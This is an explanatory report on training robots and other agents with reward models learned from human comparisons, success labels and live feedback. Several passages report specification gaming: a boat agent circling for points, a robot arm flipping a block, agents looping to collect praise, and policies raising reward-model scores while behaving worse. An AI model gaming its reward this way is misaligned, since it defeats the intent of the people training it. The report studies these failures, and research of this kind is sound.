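# Learning reward models from human judgements to train embodied and multimodal agents

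## Why agents are trained on human judgement

Learning a reward model from human judgement is a way to train an artificial agent to do things that people can easily recognise but cannot easily define. People watch the agent and judge how well it does. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and a training algorithm uses the predictions to improve the agent. Researchers apply the method to robots, video game characters and programs that operate a computer. An embodied agent acts through a physical or simulated body, and a multimodal agent handles several kinds of input or output, such as images, speech and movement. A household robot that takes spoken requests is both.

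Learning reward models from human judgements applies an older idea. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) points out that psychologists and economists have used people's choices to estimate what they value since the middle of the twentieth century. Work on training agents mostly relied instead on rewards that a programmer could write down, because human preferences take time and money to collect.

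### Reinforcement learning with one robot

Suppose someone asks a household robot to set a cup down near them. Many times a second the robot receives an observation: camera images, the positions of its own joints, the words of the request. To each observation it responds with an action, perhaps a small movement of the arm or a closing of the gripper. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, which in current systems is a neural network. One recorded attempt at the task, from start to end, is an execution. (Researchers also write "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode".)

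Reinforcement learning adds a number to this picture. After each action the robot receives a reward, *r*, and the sum of the rewards over the whole execution is the return:

*R* = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ

where *t* is the last step. Some versions shrink later rewards by a constant factor, so that early success counts for more. The learning algorithm lets the robot try things, sees which actions led to high returns, and adjusts the network so that those actions become more likely. Its target is the expected return, meaning the average over all the executions that the policy would produce.

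*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained two-armed robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Every step before the last earns a reward of −1. The last step earns 0 if the execution succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. A success that takes 300 steps therefore has a return of −299, and one that takes 400 steps has a return of −399, so a policy can raise its return only by failing less often, working faster, or both.

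The algorithm does not refer to shirts or coffee, so the designer has to use the reward to specify everything the robot should do, and this is difficult.

### What a program can check

For some tasks, the reward is easy to compute. In StarCraft and Dota, code can calculate a clear win or loss, and researchers have used that result to train powerful agents (DeepMind, *Building interactive agents in video game worlds*, 2022). The same approach can work for simple robot tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional method, which combines the distance to a target with a success condition such as "the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open". In a simulator, a program can check both directly.

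Even here, a score that is easy to compute can still be the wrong score. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) recount in *Specification gaming* that the agent instead learned to go in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

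Abramson and colleagues use the cup example to show what a reward would have to account for. The same request can be worded in many ways, so "put that mug by my elbow" and "could I have my tea within reach?" mean much the same thing. Many outcomes would satisfy it, since the cup can stand to the left or the right, on the table or on the arm of a wide chair. Other differences, such as the colour of the cup, should not matter. "Near" also has no fixed distance. Half a metre may be near enough for someone at a dining table but too far for someone lying in bed with an arm in plaster.

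Rewarding an agent for a short distance between objects can favour the wrong outcome. Given DeepMind's example instruction "Put the ball close to the box", the agent would earn the highest reward by putting the ball inside the box, since that is about as close as it can get. The speaker probably wanted the ball next to the box.

A programmer can patch such a rule. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. A better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues remark that it is easy to miss one of these three conditions. A request made in everyday language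 in an ordinary kitchen involves many more conditions that a programmer could miss.

Sensors also cannot detect some conditions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, but that cleanliness needs other evidence. If the person wanted a *clean* cup, the positions of the cup and the table would not show whether the cup was clean.

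There is some direct evidence that programmed rewards fall short for open-ended requests. Abramson and colleagues trained one version of their agent, which lives in a simulated playhouse, on programmed rewards for six narrow tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had made up. This is a single comparison, and programmed rewards for more tasks might have produced a better result.

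Patiently writing rewards by hand is not a promising plan, though, as robots become more general. Liang and colleagues observe that the effort grows with every task that a general-purpose policy takes on. People also cannot write rewards in advance for tasks they have not foreseen, and Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that follows new language commands and performs tasks absent from its training data.

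The person who asked for the cup can usually tell at a glance whether the robot has done the task. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is often easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it. The strength of the case for training on human judgement depends on how much easier evaluation is.

### The training loop

A person cannot sit beside a robot and score every movement through millions of steps of training. The reward model is there to stand in for the person. Systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly this order:

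1. **Start from a policy that copies people.** Record people doing the tasks, and train the network to imitate them.
2. **Record executions.** Let the agent attempt tasks, and keep the video together with any speech or text.
3. **Collect judgements.** People may say which of two executions is better (a comparison), whether one execution achieved its task (a success label), or at which moments the agent advanced or slipped back (marks).
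4. **Fit a reward model.** Adjust a second network until its scores agree with the judgements. For comparisons the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of preferring one execution to the difference between the two scores.
5. **Optimise the policy.** Run reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores as the reward. Pushed too far, this can raise the scores while the behaviour gets worse.
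6. **Judge again.** Record the improved agent, collect new judgements, update the reward model and repeat.

The last step matters because people can judge only the behaviour they see. As the policy improves, it begins to do things that appear nowhere in the recordings, and the reward model's scores for them are then guesses. Abramson and colleagues call such a reward model "local" because its scores are useful only for behaviour close to that of the policy that produced its data. When DeepMind's researchers ran the loop twice on requests to build towers, the second round raised the success rate from 57% to 72%.

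Training starts with imitation because an untrained network sends more or less random commands to the arm. A person comparing two attempts in which a robot only twitches beside a table has no basis for judging which is better at handling a cup. DeepMind reports that without an initial phase of imitation, its playhouse agents moved at random and spoke nonsense. People could hardly interact with them, and giving them feedback was even harder. For open-ended tasks, an agent therefore has to be reasonably competent before it can learn from human judgement.

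### Starting from imitation

The usual way to reach that competence is behavioural cloning. Engineers record people performing a task, often by remote control of the robot itself, and train the policy to give high probability to the action the person took after each observation. Training minimises the average of −log π(*a* | *o*), where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action *a* given the observation *o*. Demonstrations can carry knowledge that nobody could write down. Gao and colleagues give the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

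A well-known weakness of copying is that the policy trains on situations that other people's actions produced, but once deployed it faces situations that its own actions produce (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the robot sees a tilted cup that no demonstrator saw, and its next mistake is likely to be larger. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025), it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time by imitation, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time.

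Most recent robot policies start from a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about images. A VLM can tell a cup from a bowl, or find the person who is speaking, before it has controlled any robot.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to also output robot actions. Engineers typically train it on demonstrations with recorded actions, so a VLA usually begins as a behavioural clone and has the weakness just described.

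Robot demonstrations may not remain the only way to produce a starting policy. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations in which two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, issued low-level robot commands directly. They completed some physical tasks, though unreliably and imprecisely, and the evaluations don't establish whether their training included robot data. If such models improve, the training loop could start from one of them without a separate stage of robot demonstrations. A person would still have to judge whether the robot had completed its task, such as putting a cup in the right place.

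### Three uses of human judgement

Human judgement is used in developing agents in three ways that are easy to confuse. People can judge executions of a task to train a reward model, which is the subject of this report. They can judge a finished agent to evaluate it, which leaves the policy unchanged. They can also correct an agent while it acts, taking over the controls when something goes wrong.

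A correction marks the robot's behaviour as wrong and also shows it what to do instead. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot for shop work, a human operator watches the robot and intervenes only when its behaviour becomes erratic or starts to fail. Training then treats the operator's actions as good ones, whatever the system's own estimate of their value. This requires a skilled operator to be present at the right moment. Amin and colleagues, who also use corrections, warn that interventions disrupt the execution, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtle matters such as overall speed. Judging an outcome is less demanding for the person, and Gao and colleagues accordingly recommend reward-based training when judging outcomes is easier than labelling actions.

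In practice, systems mix these uses, which makes their results harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system that begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then combines human takeovers with rewards from a classifier, a network trained on examples to recognise success. Average success rose from 49.7% for imitation alone to 100%, but this gain came from the combination and can't all be credited to the learned reward.

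The π∗0.6 system uses human judgement in all three ways. A success label for each execution determines the reward, expert operators step in to correct large mistakes, and human raters score the resulting behaviour on several measures of quality. The full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Its learned component is slightly different from the reward model in the loop above. It is a value function, a network that estimates from any moment how many steps remain until success, and it is used to trace a good or bad outcome back to the actions responsible. For example, if the robot grips the handle of the espresso machine's filter at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to insert the filter. The label records that failure, and the value function is needed to identify the earlier grip as the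 cause.

Another reason to keep evaluation separate from training is that once a policy has been trained to raise a reward model's score, a high score is poor evidence that the policy is good. Better evidence can come only from examining the policy's behaviour afresh.

Three questions about learned rewards remain. The first is how to turn a choice between two videos, or a click at one moment of a recording, into a number that an algorithm can maximise. The second is how much training suffers when the judgements are unreliable or arrive long after the behaviour they concern. The third is which tasks suit human judgement, since someone glancing at a cup can tell where it is but may not be able to tell whether it has been washed.

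## Comparing two executions

The two recordings in a comparison may show whole executions or short clips. Interfaces often let people answer "equally good" or "can't tell" instead of picking a winner. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step, so it cannot use these judgements directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which links the judgements to rewards, comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on the analysis of paired comparisons.

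### From a choice to a number

Suppose a robot sets down a cup on two occasions. In execution A the cup lands gently beside the person's hand. In execution B it lands with a bang at the far end of the table. The Bradley–Terry model gives each execution a utility, *u*, a hidden number for how good the judge finds it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the utilities determine only how probable each answer is:

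P(A preferred) = exp *u*(A) / (exp *u*(A) + exp *u*(B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp *u*(A) leaves a formula that contains only the difference between the utilities, *d* = *u*(A) − *u*(B):

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) = σ(*d*)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%. If A's utility is higher by 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45 and the probability is 1/1.45, or 69%. A difference of 4 gives 98%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare these utilities to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

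Nobody can observe the utilities, so the reward model has to estimate them. In the standard version it scores every step of a recording and adds up the scores, which makes an execution's utility the same thing as its return. Training then searches for the scores that make people's recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −log σ(*u*(preferred) − *u*(other)), averaged over all comparisons

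For the earlier pair with a gap of 0.8, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the person chose A, as the model expected, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the person chose B. Choosing B also changes the model more, because the size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 0.69 if they chose B. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each side and moves the two utilities closer together. The same loss works for comparing two moments within one execution.

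Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the utility is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two executions' features.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two recordings carries at most one bit of information. Some things also stay unknown however many choices people make. A preference for A over B doesn't show that A was any good, since the robot may have dropped the cup both times. In the formula, adding 10 to both utilities leaves *d* unchanged, so every predicted answer stays the same.

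This does not matter for ranking executions, but it can matter a great deal once an algorithm starts maximising the scores step by step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, the same incentive to hurry that the π∗0.6 robots had. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, a five-step route earns 5 points, a ten-step route earns 10, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. A judge who compares clips of equal length would give the same answers under both rewards, because the added amount cancels, so the algorithm cannot determine from the comparisons which reward is right.

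The problem arises only when executions can end at different times, but many robot tasks end when the robot succeeds. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by removing early endings from their tasks, and also shifted the learned rewards to average zero. In tasks that do end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed reward performed catastrophically unless they added a correction.

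Comparison data also doesn't separate how much people care from how consistent they are. A judge who slightly prefers quiet movements but applies that preference every time produces the same data as a judge who cares intensely about quietness. The model will give both a large gap in utility. Some versions include a "temperature" parameter for how noisy the judge is, but someone has to set it, because doubling all the utilities changes the predicted answers in the same way as halving the noise.

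### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Researchers had trained agents on comparisons before 2017, typically on small problems and with rewards built from hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the features with neural networks and applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games.

Most of their judges were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. Clips worked much better than single frames because people need a moment to make sense of any scene. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judges spent most of their effort watching the clip rather than working out what was happening.

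The agents practised while the judges compared pairs of clips. The system used each new batch of answers to update three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and rewarded the agents with the average of the models' normalised scores. It sent judges the pairs on which the models disagreed most. It also allowed for a one-in-ten chance that an answer was random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

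These agents started from random movement, whereas the playhouse agents that DeepMind trained later started from imitation. Starting from random movement was feasible because the tasks were simple. When a simulated robot only has to move forward, a judge can see which of two attempts got further, even if it moves randomly.

To check the method, the researchers used tasks that already had a programmed reward and hid that reward from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, some agents matched or beat conventionally trained ones, but the one playing Qbert never learned to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. People spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task and judged less than 1% of what the agents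 did. Each of these results with human judges comes from a single training run.

A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again without any programmed reward. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that contractors with a two-sentence brief could have trained the robot as quickly.

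Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. Even when a program supplied the labels, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better on the simulated robots than one trained to predict each clip's exact total reward, probably because those totals varied so widely in size. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

In Pong, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

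### Do people add up rewards?

The standard loss assumes that the judge adds up the reward inside each clip and tends to pick the larger sum. For example, a robot might start six steps from a cup and lose 1 point per step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the cup, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the standard model predicts that the judge is equally likely to pick either, though almost anybody would choose the first.

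Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Write *V*(*s*) for the highest return the agent could still get from situation *s*. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = *V*(start) − (summed reward in the clip + *V*(end))

The robot starts six steps away, so *V*(start) is −6. After two steps towards the cup, *V*(end) is −4, and the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After two steps away, *V*(end) is −8, and the regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Putting regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of summed reward gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

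In other cases the two assumptions give opposite rankings. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and a clip of another car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret. The rankings can also differ when outcomes are uncertain. Regret compares the expected return of the action taken with that of the best action, so buying a lottery ticket remains a poor decision even if the ticket wins, whereas summed reward would favour buying the winning ticket.

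To see which assumption fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. The judges learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted the judges' answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them very well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers the judges actually gave.

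With about 180 preferences or more, training under either assumption always led to near-optimal policies. With fewer, the regret assumption did so more often. Summed reward had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help it. Without that part, it produced policies worse than random movement.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again found that untrained judges leaned towards regret. They then tested whether the wording of the question could change judges' answers. Some judges were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?", while a control group was asked only which path they preferred. The first wording shifted answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount.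 The second had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already close to regret. The study is weak evidence about robots because it had only nine judges per wording and used a grid game, but it does suggest that anyone collecting comparisons should choose a question that suits the loss.

Regret also has a problem, because the judge must know the best available behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it heads left. Suppose a learning algorithm correctly models the left edge as a dead end and is designed to assume that the person knows this too. It can then account for the choice only by inferring that the person values the left edge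 for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus whatever the judge expects to follow, whether or not the expectation is correct. Their algorithm learns the expectations and the rewards as two separate functions, then trains the agent on the rewards alone. In chess, the algorithm would be able to learn that people like capturing the queen because they expect it to help them win. Marklund and Van Roy support the idea with a theorem and computer experiments in which the judge has false beliefs. They also cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that real judges look ahead. This is less convincing, because the rewards that seemed to anticipate the future came from 1,400 comparisons per task that a program had generated by adding up the true reward.

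Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why training on summed reward works as well as it does, if people don't add up rewards. When judges respond to regret, the network learns each action's "advantage", which is regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores below 0. An agent that maximises these scores behaves just as it would under the true reward, and it learns more easily because each mistake lowers its score immediately. Advantage therefore works as a reward, provided the network has learned it accurately. Errors become dangerous when the scores around a loop of actions add up to more than zero, because the agent can then gain by repeating the loop forever.

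### Training the policy without a reward model

If comparisons already contain information about the best action, a separate reward model may be unnecessary. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed it. They start from a form of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which the best policy chooses it:

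advantage(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*)

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains nothing except the policy. Leaving out the discount on later steps, it is

loss = −log σ(α Σ log π(preferred actions) − α Σ log π(other actions))

Training on this loss makes the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the other clip. It resembles behavioural cloning, but it also steers the agent away from the worse example. The undetermined constant disappears because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way of training language models, is the special case in which each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same point.

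Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, and compared it with a system that learned a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning. When the policy received object positions directly, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and fewer comparisons, the two performed about equally. Contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5, and its networks had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

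The labels in these tests came from a program that calculated regret, and the method assumes that people also judge by regret. With 100 or 500 real human preferences on four standard datasets of simulated walking and hopping, contrastive preference learning was clearly ahead on one dataset and clearly behind on another, where it scored 48 against 77 for the best alternative. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the dataset where it fell behind followed fixed rules instead of responding to regret.

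Without a reward model, nothing replaces the human judge while the agent practises between rounds of judgement, and these benchmarks do not measure that drawback. Hejna and colleagues trained only on existing recordings and left learning from new ones to future work.

### When "better" has several meanings

All these methods rely on one overall judgement per pair of executions, which can be hard to give for a long task. Suppose a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one execution it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. Judges will disagree about which execution is better overall, and may change their own minds an hour later, even though they would all agree about which was cleaner and which got the toast onto the plate.

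In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), each annotator watches two complete executions side by side, types the criteria they consider relevant, such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better execution on each. For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, using 41 different labels for the criteria.

Many of those labels meant nearly the same thing, so Torne and colleagues trained a single reward model that takes the criterion as part of its input. Training a separate model for each label would have wasted data. The model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives images from the execution and a question about the execution's score on a named criterion, and it returns a number. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss from above, applied to each criterion separately. Because the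 model already captures some of the meaning of words, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related.

The reward model then scores every recorded execution on a chosen set of criteria. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy, a VLA from Physical Intelligence called π0.5, learns to reproduce the actions in each recording given its scores. The scores appear as text after the instruction, so a request to fold the shorts might be followed by "Fast: 1.2" and "Smooth: 1.2". Good and bad executions are both useful because the policy learns what behaviour corresponds to each score. When the robot is working, its operator enters high scores and the policy produces behaviour to match. The researchers can then record the new behaviour, collect more judgements and train again.

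Torne and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. These are the success rates:

| Task | Freeform criteria | One overall preference | Cloning with added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in a given bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

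The last column shows behavioural cloning on the original demonstrations plus any later attempts that succeeded. It was the next best method on average, and the gap of 38 percentage points is the paper's headline result. The middle column is more relevant to the argument about merged criteria. Its annotators gave only overall preferences, but gave far more of them to make up for the extra judgements that freeform annotators produce. On the toast task they made 1,492 comparisons and the resulting policy still succeeded only one time in ten, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference in performance.

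The cube task inflates the method's advantage, however. Its criteria were the three bowls, plus speed and smoothness, so an operator could choose a bowl by asking for a high score on it. The other methods gave the operator no way to choose, and their cubes landed more or less at random. Without that task, the averages are 73% for freeform criteria and 40% for cloning, still a gap of 33 points. On the shorts, 20 attempts per method are too few to be confident about the size of the gain.

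Results were more mixed in the two simulated tasks. When a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, freeform criteria reached 84% and a single overall preference 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. A version of the π∗0.6 method, which learns from success labels, reached 17%. In the other task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers asked for both "right peg" and "fast", the robot produced that combination even though it was absent from the data. It finished in about 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on the same number of overall preferences. When the researchers changed the requested scores, the same policy went to the left peg.

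It is less clear how much of this comes from the judgements and how much from the unusual way of training the policy. In one test, Torne and colleagues kept the multi-criterion reward model but averaged its scores into a single number and trained the policy by a different method. Success at rearranging objects fell to 18%. Because the training method also changed, the test cannot show that averaging the scores caused the drop.

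Freeform judgements were also quicker to collect, with a reported speed-up of 1.85 times per label, because annotators can give several answers after watching the videos once. But an annotator giving five judgements per pair would still spend about 2.7 times as long on each pair as someone giving a single preference.

"Freeform" also describes only part of the experiment. According to the paper's appendix, annotators wrote their own criteria for the toast task, but the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three real tasks. According to the main text, however, annotators judging the shorts first considered whether each fold had happened, then moved on to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved. If that account is right, the method has the advantage that the criteria can change to address the robot's remaining faults. The system also discards every answer of "equivalent",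 and a trained policy responds only to the criteria in its training set.

When the criteria are separated, an annotator no longer has to decide whether a clean drop beats an unhygienic success, but the operator who enters the target scores may have to make that trade-off. Torne and colleagues list how to choose those scores as an unsolved problem. An operator who requests top marks on every criterion may be asking for an execution unlike any in the training data, and so one the policy has never practised.

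## Judging one execution at a time

People can also judge an execution on its own. They may praise or scold the agent while it acts, say afterwards whether it succeeded, grade the execution, or annotate the video with a curve that rises as the task nears completion. A network learns something different from each kind of judgement.

| Judgement | What the person does | What the network learns to predict | What a high score means |
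|---|---|---|---|
| Live praise or blame | Presses a button or moves a slider as the agent acts | The person's response to an action in a given situation | Disputed (see below) |
| Success label | Watches the whole execution and answers yes or no | The probability of a yes | The task is probably done |
| Grade | Rates the whole execution, for example from 1 to 5, as for the robot reward model RoboReward | The grade | People would rate the result highly |
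| Reward curve | Draws a line over the video | Which moments rank above which, and which count as success | The task is nearly or fully complete |

Grades rank executions by quality but don't measure how far apart they are. A rater may see a bigger difference between a 2 and a 3 than between a 4 and a 5.

### Three readings of "good"

People usually give live feedback by pressing a button. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) also describes systems that read approval from facial expressions, or from the brain's electrical response to seeing a mistake. In each case, the algorithm receives a positive or negative number shortly after an action, and the algorithm's designer has to decide what that number measures.

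Suppose a person is teaching a virtual dog to walk to a mat three steps away. They say "good" (+1) when the dog steps towards the mat and stay silent (0) when it steps away. The session ends when the dog arrives.

If the algorithm treats praise as reward, it looks for the behaviour with the largest total. Walking straight to the mat earns 3 points. Stepping forward and back earns 1 point every two steps, or 10 points after 20 steps, so the dog earns the most by never reaching the mat. Scolding the dog (−1) for each backward step would remove the incentive, but a milder −0.5 would not, since each forward-and-back cycle would still earn half a point. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which treating feedback as reward often led to such "positive reward cycles".

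The agent gains from repeating the loop only because the trainer stops praising it once it reaches the mat. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers a trainer who never stops giving feedback, with 1 for every right action and 0 for every wrong one. Each wrong action then loses the agent a point it can't recover, so the agent with the highest total does exactly what the trainer intends.

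TAMER ("training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement"), a method from 2008, treats praise as a judgement of long-run value. Karalus and Lindner (2021) explain in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* that it assumes the person has already taken the future into account. A network *H*(*s*, *a*) learns to predict the person's response to action *a* in situation *s*, and the agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. For the dog, a step towards the mat scores 1 and a step away scores 0, so it walks to the mat. It has no incentive to walk in loops because the agent never adds up its praise.

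COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats praise as a statement about the agent's habits. "Good" means better than what the agent usually does, or in symbols:

advantage(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the return the agent can expect from situation *s* if it follows its current policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if it first takes action *a* and then follows that policy. The advantage in the previous section was never above zero because it compared each action with the best available one, but this advantage compares the action with the current policy and can be positive.

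COACH has no reward model. It uses the feedback *f* to adjust the policy's parameters θ directly:

change in θ = α · *f* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes the action more probable, blame makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. A trainer can therefore stop praising a dog that has learned its route. The advantage of a habitual action is zero anyway, because *Q* equals *V*. A trainer can also praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it once the agent can do better.

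### What people do when they train a dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the agent's habits. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some people had a "bad" dog, which walked straight through the green. Others had an "alright" dog, which avoided the green but took a detour, or a "good" dog, which took the shortest permitted route. People rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

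Each dog was consistently bad, alright or good for two runs, and then every dog took the detour on the third. The average score for the first step of that third run was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. People scored the same step positively or negatively depending on what the dog had done before.

This is good evidence against any method that assumes a fixed response to each action, as TAMER does. It fits the advantage reading less neatly than MacGlashan and colleagues suggest, however. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people marked it down. The good dog, which had got worse, should have received the harshest response, but its average was slightly higher than the alright dog's. (The difference between those two groups was not statistically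 significant.)

They also trained a small wheeled robot, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, which spreads each human response over the preceding fraction of a second, it learned the three simplest but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons.

TAMER also forgot earlier training. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was less than the total TAMER had learned to predict for staying still, so it lowered the estimate for that action and the robot drove forward. The comparison with COACH is informal, and the only trainer was a co-author who used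 the teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

Shah and colleagues show that the original COACH algorithm ignores discounting, which many tasks use to give later rewards less weight. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10 more a step later, while going right earns 10 at once. If a one-step delay halves a reward's value, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH still learns to go left. Shah and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly consistent trainer, a corrected version converges whether the feedback is reward, advantage or a plain right-or-wrong signal.

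Karalus and Lindner consider it an open question which kind of feedback people prefer to give. A designer can avoid the problem by asking a question whose answer has only one meaning.

### Success labels

"Did the robot fold the shirt?" has a yes-or-no answer once someone has defined what counts as folded. A success classifier learns to predict that answer from an image or a video. If it gives success a probability *p*, its loss is −log *p* for an execution that people labelled a success and −log(1 − *p*) for one they labelled a failure.

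This is closely related to the Bradley–Terry loss, but the classifier computes *p* = σ(*u*) from the utility of one execution instead of the difference between two. Adding 10 to every utility would cancel out in the Bradley–Terry model, but it changes the classifier's predictions because a utility of zero means a 50% chance of success. Success labels therefore show whether an execution was any good, which comparisons leave undetermined.

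Liang and colleagues point out that a classifier can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. If every failure in the training data shows a dropped cup, the classifier may accept a cup the robot has carefully placed beside the wrong person. The camera also has to capture whatever determines whether the execution succeeded.

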